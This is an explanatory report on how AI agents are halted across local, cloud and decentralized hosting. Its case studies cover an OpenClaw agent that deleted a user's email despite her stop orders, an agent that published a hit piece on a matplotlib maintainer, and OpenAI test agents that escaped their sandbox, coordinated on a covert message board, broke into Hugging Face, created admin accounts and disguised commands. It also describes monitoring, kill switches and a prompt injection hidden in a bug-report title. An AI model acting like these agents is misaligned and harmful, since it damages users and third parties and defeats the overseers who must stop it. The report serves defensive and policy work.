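# Shutting Down AI Agents on Local, Cloud and Decentralized Hosting

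## What has to be stopped, and who can stop it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps. It might answer email, write and run software, or buy things through its owner's accounts. Shutting an agent down means halting it and keeping it halted. This can take a single keystroke if the agent runs on one computer and its owner is at the keyboard. It is harder if the agent runs on someone else's machines, its parts run in several places, or nobody knows where it is.

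An AI kill switch is any prepared means of halting an AI system quickly, at any level from one process to a data center. Bills in the US Congress would require kill switches, and interest in them grew after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Factories and chemical plants have long had emergency stops. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says that a factory has one big switch, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality." Much of the difficulty is that an agent has several parts, and different people control them.

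### The parts of an agent

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent built on a language model as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. The harness is ordinary software that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps its memory. It works in a loop, sending the model a description of the situation, receiving a proposed action, carrying it out and sending back the result.

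A model cannot act on its own. If someone asks it to send an email, it produces a request, and a program with access to the email account, called the harness, sends the message. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) concludes that conventional measures will stop the harness whatever the model produces, because the harness is conventional software. Once the harness is stopped, the model has no way to act, though it still answers its other users. If only the model is stopped, the harness gets no new instructions from it, but may still carry out those it already has, and some harnesses can switch to another model.

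Deleting an agent's memory does not stop it from running. A model keeps nothing between calls, as *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, explains, and any continuity the agent has comes from text that the harness stores and feeds back in. Deleting that text makes the agent lose its place in a task and destroys evidence that investigators could have used.

Every agent also needs a person, a timer, or an incoming message to start it. Removing only this trigger prevents the next run but leaves the current one going. People probably make the opposite mistake more often, killing the current run and forgetting the timer.

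Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program use an account or service. An agent without them can keep computing, but it can no longer reach the mailbox, bank or cloud account. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. The claim that the block holds against an agent trying to evade it comes from MuleSoft itself.

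Cutting off an agent's money can also stop it, but more slowly. Most agents need to pay for model calls, rented machines or both. When the account is empty, the agent runs until the supplier cuts it off, which may take days if someone has paid in advance. An agent that runs its own copy of a model on its owner's computer needs little beyond electricity.

Switching off the hardware stops every program on the machine, including those unrelated to the agent. Perez points out that it may also corrupt the logs. If the harness and its files exist elsewhere, someone can start the agent again.

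### Where the parts run

When an agent is said to run "on a laptop", often only its harness is there. Claude Code and OpenClaw are two widely used harnesses. According to *SkVM* (2026), part of a harness's job is to manage the connection to the model's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. The model itself usually runs in a company's data center. The laptop's owner can interrupt the agent by closing the harness, and the model company can do so by refusing its requests, but either action leaves the other component in place.

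Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. If the harness and the weights are on the same laptop, only the laptop's owner can stop the agent.

An agent can be hosted in four main ways. It may run on its user's own device or on a rented cloud machine, where the customer, called a cloud tenant, controls the software and the provider controls the physical computer. It may also run as a serverless function, which is code that a cloud provider starts on demand and ends after each run, so the customer has no machine to manage. Finally, it may run on decentralized compute, which is capacity rented from many independent machine owners through a marketplace, usually paid for in cryptocurrency. The table shows who can take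 each part away.

| Part | Own device | Rented cloud machine | Serverless function | Decentralized compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model called over the internet | Model company | Model company | Model company | Model company |
| Harness, and any model run from downloaded weights | Device owner | Tenant; the provider can suspend the machine | Tenant; the provider can disable the function | Renter; each owner can stop only their own machine |
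| Memory | Device owner | Tenant; the provider holds the disks | Tenant, usually through a separate storage service | Renter, on the rented machines or elsewhere |
| Trigger or schedule | Device owner | Tenant | Tenant sets it and the provider runs it | Renter, often from outside the marketplace |
| Credentials | Account holder and issuing service | Account holder and issuing service | Account holder and issuing service | Account holder and issuing service |
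| Money | Whoever pays the power and model bills | Tenant, through a billing account | Tenant, through a billing account | Whoever holds the key to the crypto wallet |
| Hardware | Device owner | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Many independent owners |

Two of the rows are the same in every column because a model company can refuse requests, and a bank or email service can cancel a token, without knowing anything about the machine the harness runs on. Defenders can therefore act against an agent even when they cannot reach that machine. An agent with downloaded weights on decentralized compute is harder to stop, because no model company handles its requests and no single owner controls the hardware. Defenders can then act only through whatever outside accounts the agent still uses.

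Perez also concludes that control is divided, but starts from a list of six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system. The list has no separate entries for money or triggers, which matter more once an agent runs unattended.

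### Ending a process and ending an agent

A computer runs each program as one or more processes. An administrator can end a process with a single command, but the agent may well continue running.

An agent may restart after its process is killed. Many server programs run under a supervisor, a small program that restarts them after a crash, and a supervisor can treat a killed process as a crashed one. Agent platforms have begun to deal with this. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes how NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in a restricted area called a sandbox, issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones whenever a sandbox restarts. Deleting the sandbox also cuts off its supervisor, so a frozen agent cannot resume.

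An agent may also have copies. Some harnesses can start sub-agents that work in parallel, and stopping the parent does not necessarily stop them. Under *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal control of agents, canceling one credential also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This works only for credentials inside the system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent has started or handed to other agents. Without a record like this, nobody knows how many agents and processes there are to stop.

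The third problem is that an agent's credentials may still work after it is shut down, which leaves a way into the company's systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that companies treat the agent like a departing employee and delete its identity in the central directory, which also invalidates the credentials tied to it.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's work continues after its operator has done everything that seems necessary to stop it. The agent places a message in a queue on another company's system and makes a reservation there. The operator then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees the local process exit. All three of the operator's observations are correct, but the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker picks it up and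 turns the reservation into a completed action.

The proposed remedy has two parts. The operator withdraws the agent's authority at its source, and every service that could still complete an action refuses anything that depends on the old authority. In a small test without real outside providers, canceling alone let an already scheduled action through, and so did withdrawing authority alone. Both measures together blocked it. The method needs cooperation from each service involved, which is hard to get when an agent has used dozens of them. Ordinary stop controls offer less protection. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found none in which a pause, cancellation or timeout reliably prevented further actions from taking effect.

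No form of stopping recalls an email or reverses a payment.

### Five steps and the time to stop

Before anyone can call an agent stopped, five things must happen. Someone has to detect that it is doing harm, locate the parts that matter, authorize an intervention, act, and verify that the agent has actually ceased. The time to stop is the sum of the five durations, counted from the moment the harmful activity begins:

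time to stop = detect + locate + authorize + act + verify

When steps overlap, only the time each one adds should count. The sum is useful mainly because the steps' durations differ so much. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA states that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. OpenAI needed four days to trace the July 2026 intrusion to its own agents, and a faster switch would not have shortened that time.

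Authorization can take minutes or months, depending on who must agree. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must now pause flagged activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Authorization can also be too easy. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

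Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, no stop occurred. When a stop was possible but didn't happen, informational and economic harms mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to act, while physical harms and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity. Incident reports are often thin, so the exact share is uncertain, but the split suggests that new legal powers alone would do little to help stop agents.

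Stopping an agent usually combines several measures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises responders to revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, freeze queues and take snapshots of the sandboxes, while preserving logs and memory for investigators. It measures the response by the time taken to contain the incident. Containment can come well before verification, especially when work has spread to other companies' systems.

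Verification is the step people are most tempted to skip, because an agent that has gone silent looks like one that has stopped. Zhu and Wang allow three results: the agent's authority is exhausted, it is still live, or its status is unknown. They count a timeout or an unreachable service as unknown, never as success.

### Narrow and broad interventions

Someone still has to choose where to act, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, provides a scheme for this choice. It sorts interventions by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown order and need not be the system's developer. Each level also offers a choice of intervention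 actions, ranging from narrow to broad. On the network, an owner can block a single internet address or cut connections among many. At the infrastructure level, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data center.

Broader interventions tend to do more collateral damage, because other people depend on the same address range, model or building. A narrower order can also do such damage, as in a case from June 2026 that Perez describes. The US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access to the public one did not return until July 1. In the meantime, every agent that relied on those models lost them, wherever its harness ran.

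The right level depends on the incident. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking internet addresses, restricting API access, blocking harnesses or disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once and more coordination among those who control them. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials ask where the incident originates, what the least disruptive effective intervention is, who controls it and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify the result. These questions largely match the five steps, but they start after detection.

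How narrowly defenders can intervene depends mostly on how precisely they can locate the agent. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and that acting on a global scale would be almost impossible. Defenders can unplug the machine if they know which one it is, but if they know only the region or the provider, they have to disrupt many bystanders and may still miss the agent because data centers can have backup power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centers kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

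## Agents on personal machines: two OpenClaw incidents of February 2026

Two incidents in February 2026, both involving a free program called OpenClaw, show that an agent on its owner's computer can keep running after it starts causing harm. Such an agent should be the easiest kind to stop, because the owner knows which machine it runs on and can switch it off without anyone's permission. In one incident, a Meta safety director had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email. In the other, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and its anonymous operator left it running for six more days.

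### How OpenClaw runs

OpenClaw is an open-source harness first released under other names in November 2025. According to Krebs on Security (2026), its developers designed it to run on the user's computer and to act without waiting for a prompt. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of such agents, describes it as a framework that connects language models to persistent memory, tools, scheduling and messaging channels.

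OpenClaw is built around a program called the gateway, which links the model to chat apps, browser sessions and online services. The gateway can run on a home computer or on a virtual machine in the cloud, as *Agents Unleashed* explains. The user typically writes to the agent from a phone, through an app such as WhatsApp or Signal. The gateway passes the message to the model and carries out the commands the model returns.

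The user also picks the model. *Entries for April 2026* (2026), a software developer's blog, recommends open-source harnesses like OpenClaw because users can switch to another provider or to local hardware if their provider raises its prices. Users whose provider has cut them off can switch in the same way.

Owners can stop only the agents they know about. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began on January 28, 2026, when an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report. The attack put OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it. Any of these owners could have removed it if they had known to look for it.

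### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Her OpenClaw agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, so she tried it on her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her account and a screenshot of the chat on his blog on February 23, and his post is the fullest record of the timing (Willison, 2026).

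The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a shorter version. Yue's instruction to wait for approval was in the older part, and by her account the shorter version omitted it, which left the model with the task of tidying the inbox but no instruction to wait.

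At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on issuing commands, one of which included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted the agent, and killed all the processes on it. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

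This account is based on Yue's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) draws on a single news report about them.

### Asking the model and stopping the program

The lost instruction explains why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after Yue told it three times to stop. Her orders probably failed because they went to the model as conversation, and she needed to send a command to the program.

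OpenClaw's gateway handles some commands itself, without relying on the model. *Slash commands*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, says that most of these commands must stand alone in a message and start with a slash. A January 2026 copy of the page already included "/stop", which makes the gateway end the current run. An ordinary message goes to the model as text, and the model may or may not follow it.

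Yue typed her stop messages in plain English, and within about two days OpenClaw's developers released a version that also accepted plain phrases. According to the release notes, *npm openclaw 2026.2.24* (2026), the new triggers include "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that", and exclamation marks no longer matter. The Openclaw Newsletter covered this release in the same issue as the news about Yue's inbox. OpenClaw's help page now includes all three of her stop messages. The gateway probably did not recognize those phrases before, since the developers added them.

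Yue's orders may also have reached the model too late. The June 2026 version of OpenClaw offered several settings for messages that arrived during a run. One passed them to the model after the current tool calls finished. Two others held them until the run was over, too late for an order to stop it. A fourth aborted the run immediately. If Yue's agent was holding messages in February, her orders did not reach the model while it was deleting.

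The new phrases help only when they make up the whole message. A frightened user might type "Stop deleting my email", which is not on the list. The help page also gives separate instructions for background processes, which suggests that aborting a run does not always end them.

Killing the processes worked because the operating system stopped them directly. Neither the gateway nor the model had to receive, interpret or follow an instruction. Once the gateway stopped, nothing could send another delete command to the mailbox.

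Running to the computer helped mainly because it gave Yue access to the operating system. If she had set up remote login, she could have killed the same processes from her phone. She could also have revoked the agent's access in her email account's security settings, which would have blocked further deletions even if the program kept running. But finding the right page in a panic might well have taken longer than running to the computer.

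A rule in the harness would have been better protection than an instruction to ask first, because an instruction is only text that compaction can remove. If the gateway had refused every delete command until Yue pressed a button, the protection would have worked even after the model lost the instruction.

Afterward Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. It replied that it did and had violated it, and according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it promised that this would not happen again. Neither answer gives much assurance. Yue's question had just restated the instruction, so the model could agree without having retained it. Like the original instruction, a promise in a chat can be lost to compaction. The exchange does show that the agent was running again, because Yue had ended a run but the agent was still available.

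Acting was the only one of the five steps that gave Yue much trouble. She was watching the chat, knew where the agent was, and had the right to stop it.

### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code. In February an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share their work. Willison notes that the account was responding to a task labeled "good first issue" and that Shambaugh closed the request to add the change. Part of Shambaugh's first post about the incident survives in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

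The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and searched the internet for personal information about him. On February 11 it published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his "fiefdom". Shambaugh analyzed the agent's GitHub activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and found that it had been active continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the post eight hours into that period. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent later apologized and kept submitting code to other projects.

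Shambaugh had no way to find the machine. He asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. To prove that they controlled the agent, he asked anyone who claimed it to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

The operator came forward anonymously within days. Shambaugh's post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), gives the operator's account of the setup. The agent had its own accounts and ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running as a program on a real one. The operator switched among models from several providers, so that no company saw everything the agent did. They had told the agent to create and manage its own timed reminders for almost everything, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. They called the project a social experiment. The operator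 did not explain why the agent ran for six days after the attack.

How far the agent acted alone remains uncertain. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that it wrote and published the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. He argues that the difference matters little to other people, since targeted harassment now takes little effort either way. It matters more for shutdown, because ending an agent that acted alone removes the source of the harm, while an operator who wanted the attack can start another agent under a new name.

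### What each party could have stopped

Shambaugh could refuse the agent's code, block its account, or report the account to GitHub. According to the options on the crabby-rathbun profile, a block only keeps the account out of the blocker's own projects and notifications. He could not have removed the post himself or kept the agent away from other projects.

GitHub could have done far more, because the agent's code requests and comments were on the site and its blog used GitHub's web hosting. GitHub could have stopped nearly everything the agent was visibly doing by suspending one account and its pages. The virtual machine would have kept running, though, and the operator could have given the agent an account elsewhere. After hearing from the operator, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted the evidence kept. Freezing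 the account but leaving its history readable would have stopped the agent's activity on GitHub without removing the evidence.

A model provider could have refused the agent's requests, but it would first have needed to connect them with the blog post. Shambaugh didn't know which companies to contact, and each of them saw only part of the agent's work. A refusal from one would also have left the operator free to use another. Providers can cut people off, as when OpenClaw's own creator temporarily lost access to Anthropic's models in April. Reece (2026), in *Peter Steinberger temporarily blocked from Claude*, guesses that the reason was commercial, so the case is not evidence of a working procedure for dangerous agents.

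Some bystanders seem to have tried to stop the agent themselves. Readers of Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue, presumably hoping the agent would read it. An agent that can switch to another company's model can get around this, and this one was still submitting code when Shambaugh wrote. Chatbots often broke off when Shambaugh asked them to research the incident, possibly because of the same string, as two of his readers thought.

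Identifying the operator through the courts would have been slow. Shambaugh told Weiss (2026) in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that this would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then one to Google, and perhaps more after that. OpenClaw's developers could not have helped either, since anyone can run the program without them. If the virtual machine was on a rented server, the hosting company could have suspended it after an abuse report, but if it was on the operator's own computer, there was no hosting company to contact.

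That left the operator, who could have stopped the agent easily by shutting down the virtual machine. This would have ended the gateway, the timed reminders and any background processes together. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw without this kind of isolation. The operator had used the virtual machine to protect their own data, but did not use it to stop the agent for six days.

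No outsider could fully verify the shutdown. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's GitHub account was no longer active, and Weiss described the agent as shut down in the March interview. But the account would also be inactive if the agent had moved to a new one. The operator has also published SOUL.md, the text file that set the agent's personality, so anyone with OpenClaw can start a similar agent.

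Weiss asked whether someone could have told the agent to behave better instead. Shambaugh replied that changing its core personality would be no different from shutting it down and starting something else. One practical difference for the people it deals with is that the edited agent would keep its accounts and credentials.

### When the model runs on the same machine

The provider of a remote model can refuse an agent's requests, close the customer's account or withdraw the model, and its records of past requests may help investigators. If Yue's provider had cut her agent off at 6:01, the deletions would have stopped as soon as the harness needed another instruction from the model, but a script already looping through the inbox would have run to the end.

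When an agent's open-weight model runs on the same computer as the agent, no company can notice a pattern in the requests or refuse them. Shambaugh says in his analysis of the agent's activity that self-regulation by the major AI labs will not help with open models on personal computers, which he describes as already widespread. He told Weiss that because both the harness and the model can be open source, no central actor can impose limits on someone who means harm.

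The effect of cutting the internet connection also depends on where the model runs. An agent with a remote model can finish only the commands it already has. One with a local model can keep working on the computer's files and try its outside accounts again when the connection returns.

Memory is the main limit on what a home computer can run. The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a home computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 500 gigabytes at the same precision, far more than most people have at home. Local agents therefore tend to use smaller models, which are generally less capable. This reduces the risk only modestly, because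 a model doesn't need to be very capable to trash email in a loop or write an abusive blog post. A weaker model may also be more likely to lose track of an instruction to ask first.

When the model is local, killing the processes still works, and outside services can still close the agent's accounts. But outsiders lose a way to stop an agent whose owner is unwilling, unreachable or unaware. *Personality self replicators* warns that OpenClaw-style agents that learned to spread could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses.

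An owner who wants to shut down an agent should confirm that it has stopped by looking for running processes on the computer itself, not by relying on the chat. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. An intruder who gets in through one can alter the messages the owner sees and copy every credential the agent uses, so the owner should also replace those credentials, even after the agent is gone.

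## An agent collective in its developer's own cluster: OpenAI, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and then took over part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI had trained the models, supplied the harness and controlled the cluster (the linked machines on which the agents ran), so it could end a test without asking anyone and should have been able to stop the agents easily. But about 18 days passed between the first leak of data from Hugging Face's servers and the shutdown of the last known copy of a related model.

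The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. They escaped their isolated test environment through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used this service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records for the evaluation group METR.

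Ending any one agent would have achieved little, because so many were sharing their findings. Some agents read the board and declined to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical", but the others carried on without them. Agents sometimes paused when other agents asked them to, but one complained on the board that another group had ignored its requests.

### Warnings before the intrusion

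According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May.

OpenAI had a better chance to stop the agents on June 27, when an alert reported scanning inside the research network, according to a technical report it published in August. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the test was meant to involve hacking, so they may have thought it was working as planned.

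The agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before the alert, and they kept using it for another week. Late on July 4, their traffic overloaded the service and took it down. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken it over. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

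A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on July 6 (all times are UTC), and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

OpenAI had shut down a service that the agents were misusing, but they still had a reason to misuse it. Many of them had tasks that no model had ever solved, and they were looking for another way to pass. The rebuild erased the old board, but OpenAI had trained its internal research model while that board existed, and agents running the model soon built another. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident either did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier.

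Stopping the one run on June 27 might not have prevented the intrusion either. Other runs used the same service and the same model, so OpenAI would have had to pause all of these tests until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

### How Hugging Face contained its side

The agents first extracted data from one of Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11. They spread through several of the company's clusters over the weekend. Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents they were, which model they used or where they were running.

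Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the response. An AI-assisted monitoring system flagged the intrusion. Staff fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed the agents' foothold from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to learn what the agents had touched. It first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Agents that run on such models are harder to stop because they don't depend on a provider, but in this case that independence helped the defenders.

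Accounts of how quickly Hugging Face acted are hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agents were inside for about three days before detection and that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the whole intrusion at about two and a half days, with the last recovered action at 14:14 on July 13. The company wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which fits a late detection better.

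Hugging Face's measures may not be the only reason the attack ended. Many of the agents' runs at OpenAI stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own machines. OpenAI's tests continued, and between July 13 and July 19 agents turned to OpenAI's internal network.

### Whether an outside warning came first

Hugging Face published its notice three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the shutdown, but it did not identify the attacker. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

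OpenAI says the July 19 alert came from its own security tool, concerned its own network and at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders discovered the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk by OpenAI.

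Reuters had reported earlier that OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack for several days. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's later timeline agrees with Reuters about the delay, showing that OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face's notice and nine days after the intrusion began. OpenAI discovered the attack on its own network without help, but it needed Hugging Face's help to learn what its agents had done outside it.

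### The shutdown, July 19 to 29

The alert came at 12:03 on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. At 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They gained full control of one of the underlying machines at 15:59, and at 16:48 one agent created a new administrator account.

In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six pods (groups of programs that a cluster runs as a unit) that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories on the package service the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs, cut off outbound network access for the research workloads and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

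Ending the runs without this cleanup would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on July 19 in which another internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. The earlier agents did not need to be running. Some access tokens that agents had obtained on July 9 were valid for a year.

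OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, two days before members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using models from the internal model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family.

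OpenAI says its products remained available throughout. The tests ran in a separate research environment, so OpenAI could keep serving customers. But it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of such training was still on hold in late August.

### How long each step took

OpenAI's timeline is precise enough to estimate the five steps. The table counts from the first leak of data at Hugging Face.

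| Step | Measured from | Measured to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | First data leak at Hugging Face, July 11, 04:38 | OpenAI's alert, July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Locate | Alert, July 19, 12:03 | Link to the ExploitGym runs, exact time unknown | Less than 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Authorize | Link to the ExploitGym runs | Responders begin stopping them, 17:37 | The rest of the same 5 hours 34 minutes |
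| Act | Responders begin stopping the runs, July 19, 17:37 | Shutdown of the last known checkpoint, July 29 | 9 to 10 days |
| Verify | Staff report all workloads shut down, July 23 | Discovery of one more checkpoint, July 29 | About 6 days, overlapping with "act" |

OpenAI had blocked all new launches of the ExploitGym test by the end of July 20, about 30 hours after responders began work. Locking down every copy of the models took more than a week longer.

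Detection looks like the other main failure, though this depends on when the count starts. If it starts when the agents gained administrator access in June, detection took about a day and authorization took 22 days. The monitoring tool raised its alert and responders identified the run responsible, but nobody ordered the tests to stop for good until July 19.

The checkpoint found on July 29 had little traffic, which may be why staff missed it. Monitoring activity is a poor way to find a little-used copy, so a company needs a full list of its checkpoints and the jobs that use them before it can confirm that a model is off. The July 25 stop order suggests that the July 23 report was premature, since little would have been left to stop if every workload had already ended.

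The agents' records were imperfect evidence too. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see.

Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's response was outside the scope of the METR investigation, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events up to July 13. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was working on OpenAI's behalf.

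### What OpenAI could not switch off

The agents had left things running or stored on three outside companies' systems, where OpenAI had no authority. On Hugging Face's servers, they had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. Even if OpenAI had killed every agent on July 12, this program would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it.

The second company was Modal, which rents out computing capacity. Agents took over a Modal customer's container (an isolated package of software) and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account on July 30 to say that an unknown third party had set up the application in the container. Only that third party or Modal could have shut it down directly.

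OpenAI calls the third company "Organization 1". Agents found a leaked login for one of its users and kept stolen credentials and attack files in that user's account. OpenAI arranged to preserve the public files before removing them. These files included the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two investigations.

OpenAI could have cut the agents off from all three companies at once by closing its network's internet connections, as it did on July 20. This would have stopped new commands from going out, but each company would still have had to clean up its own systems.

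### Pausing unless staff clear the alert

OpenAI has since changed what happens when an alert arrives. Its main new safeguard is wider use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI system reads another's actions and the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI already had such monitors, but they did not run on the tests in this incident.

The monitors now page researchers and security staff, with a goal of notifying them within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas on June 27 staff needed a reason to stop the run.

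If the second 30-minute limit had applied to the July 19 alert, a pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But responders would have had to know what to pause, and they didn't connect the alert to ExploitGym until later. An alert from a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning should be easier to act on because it points to a particular run.

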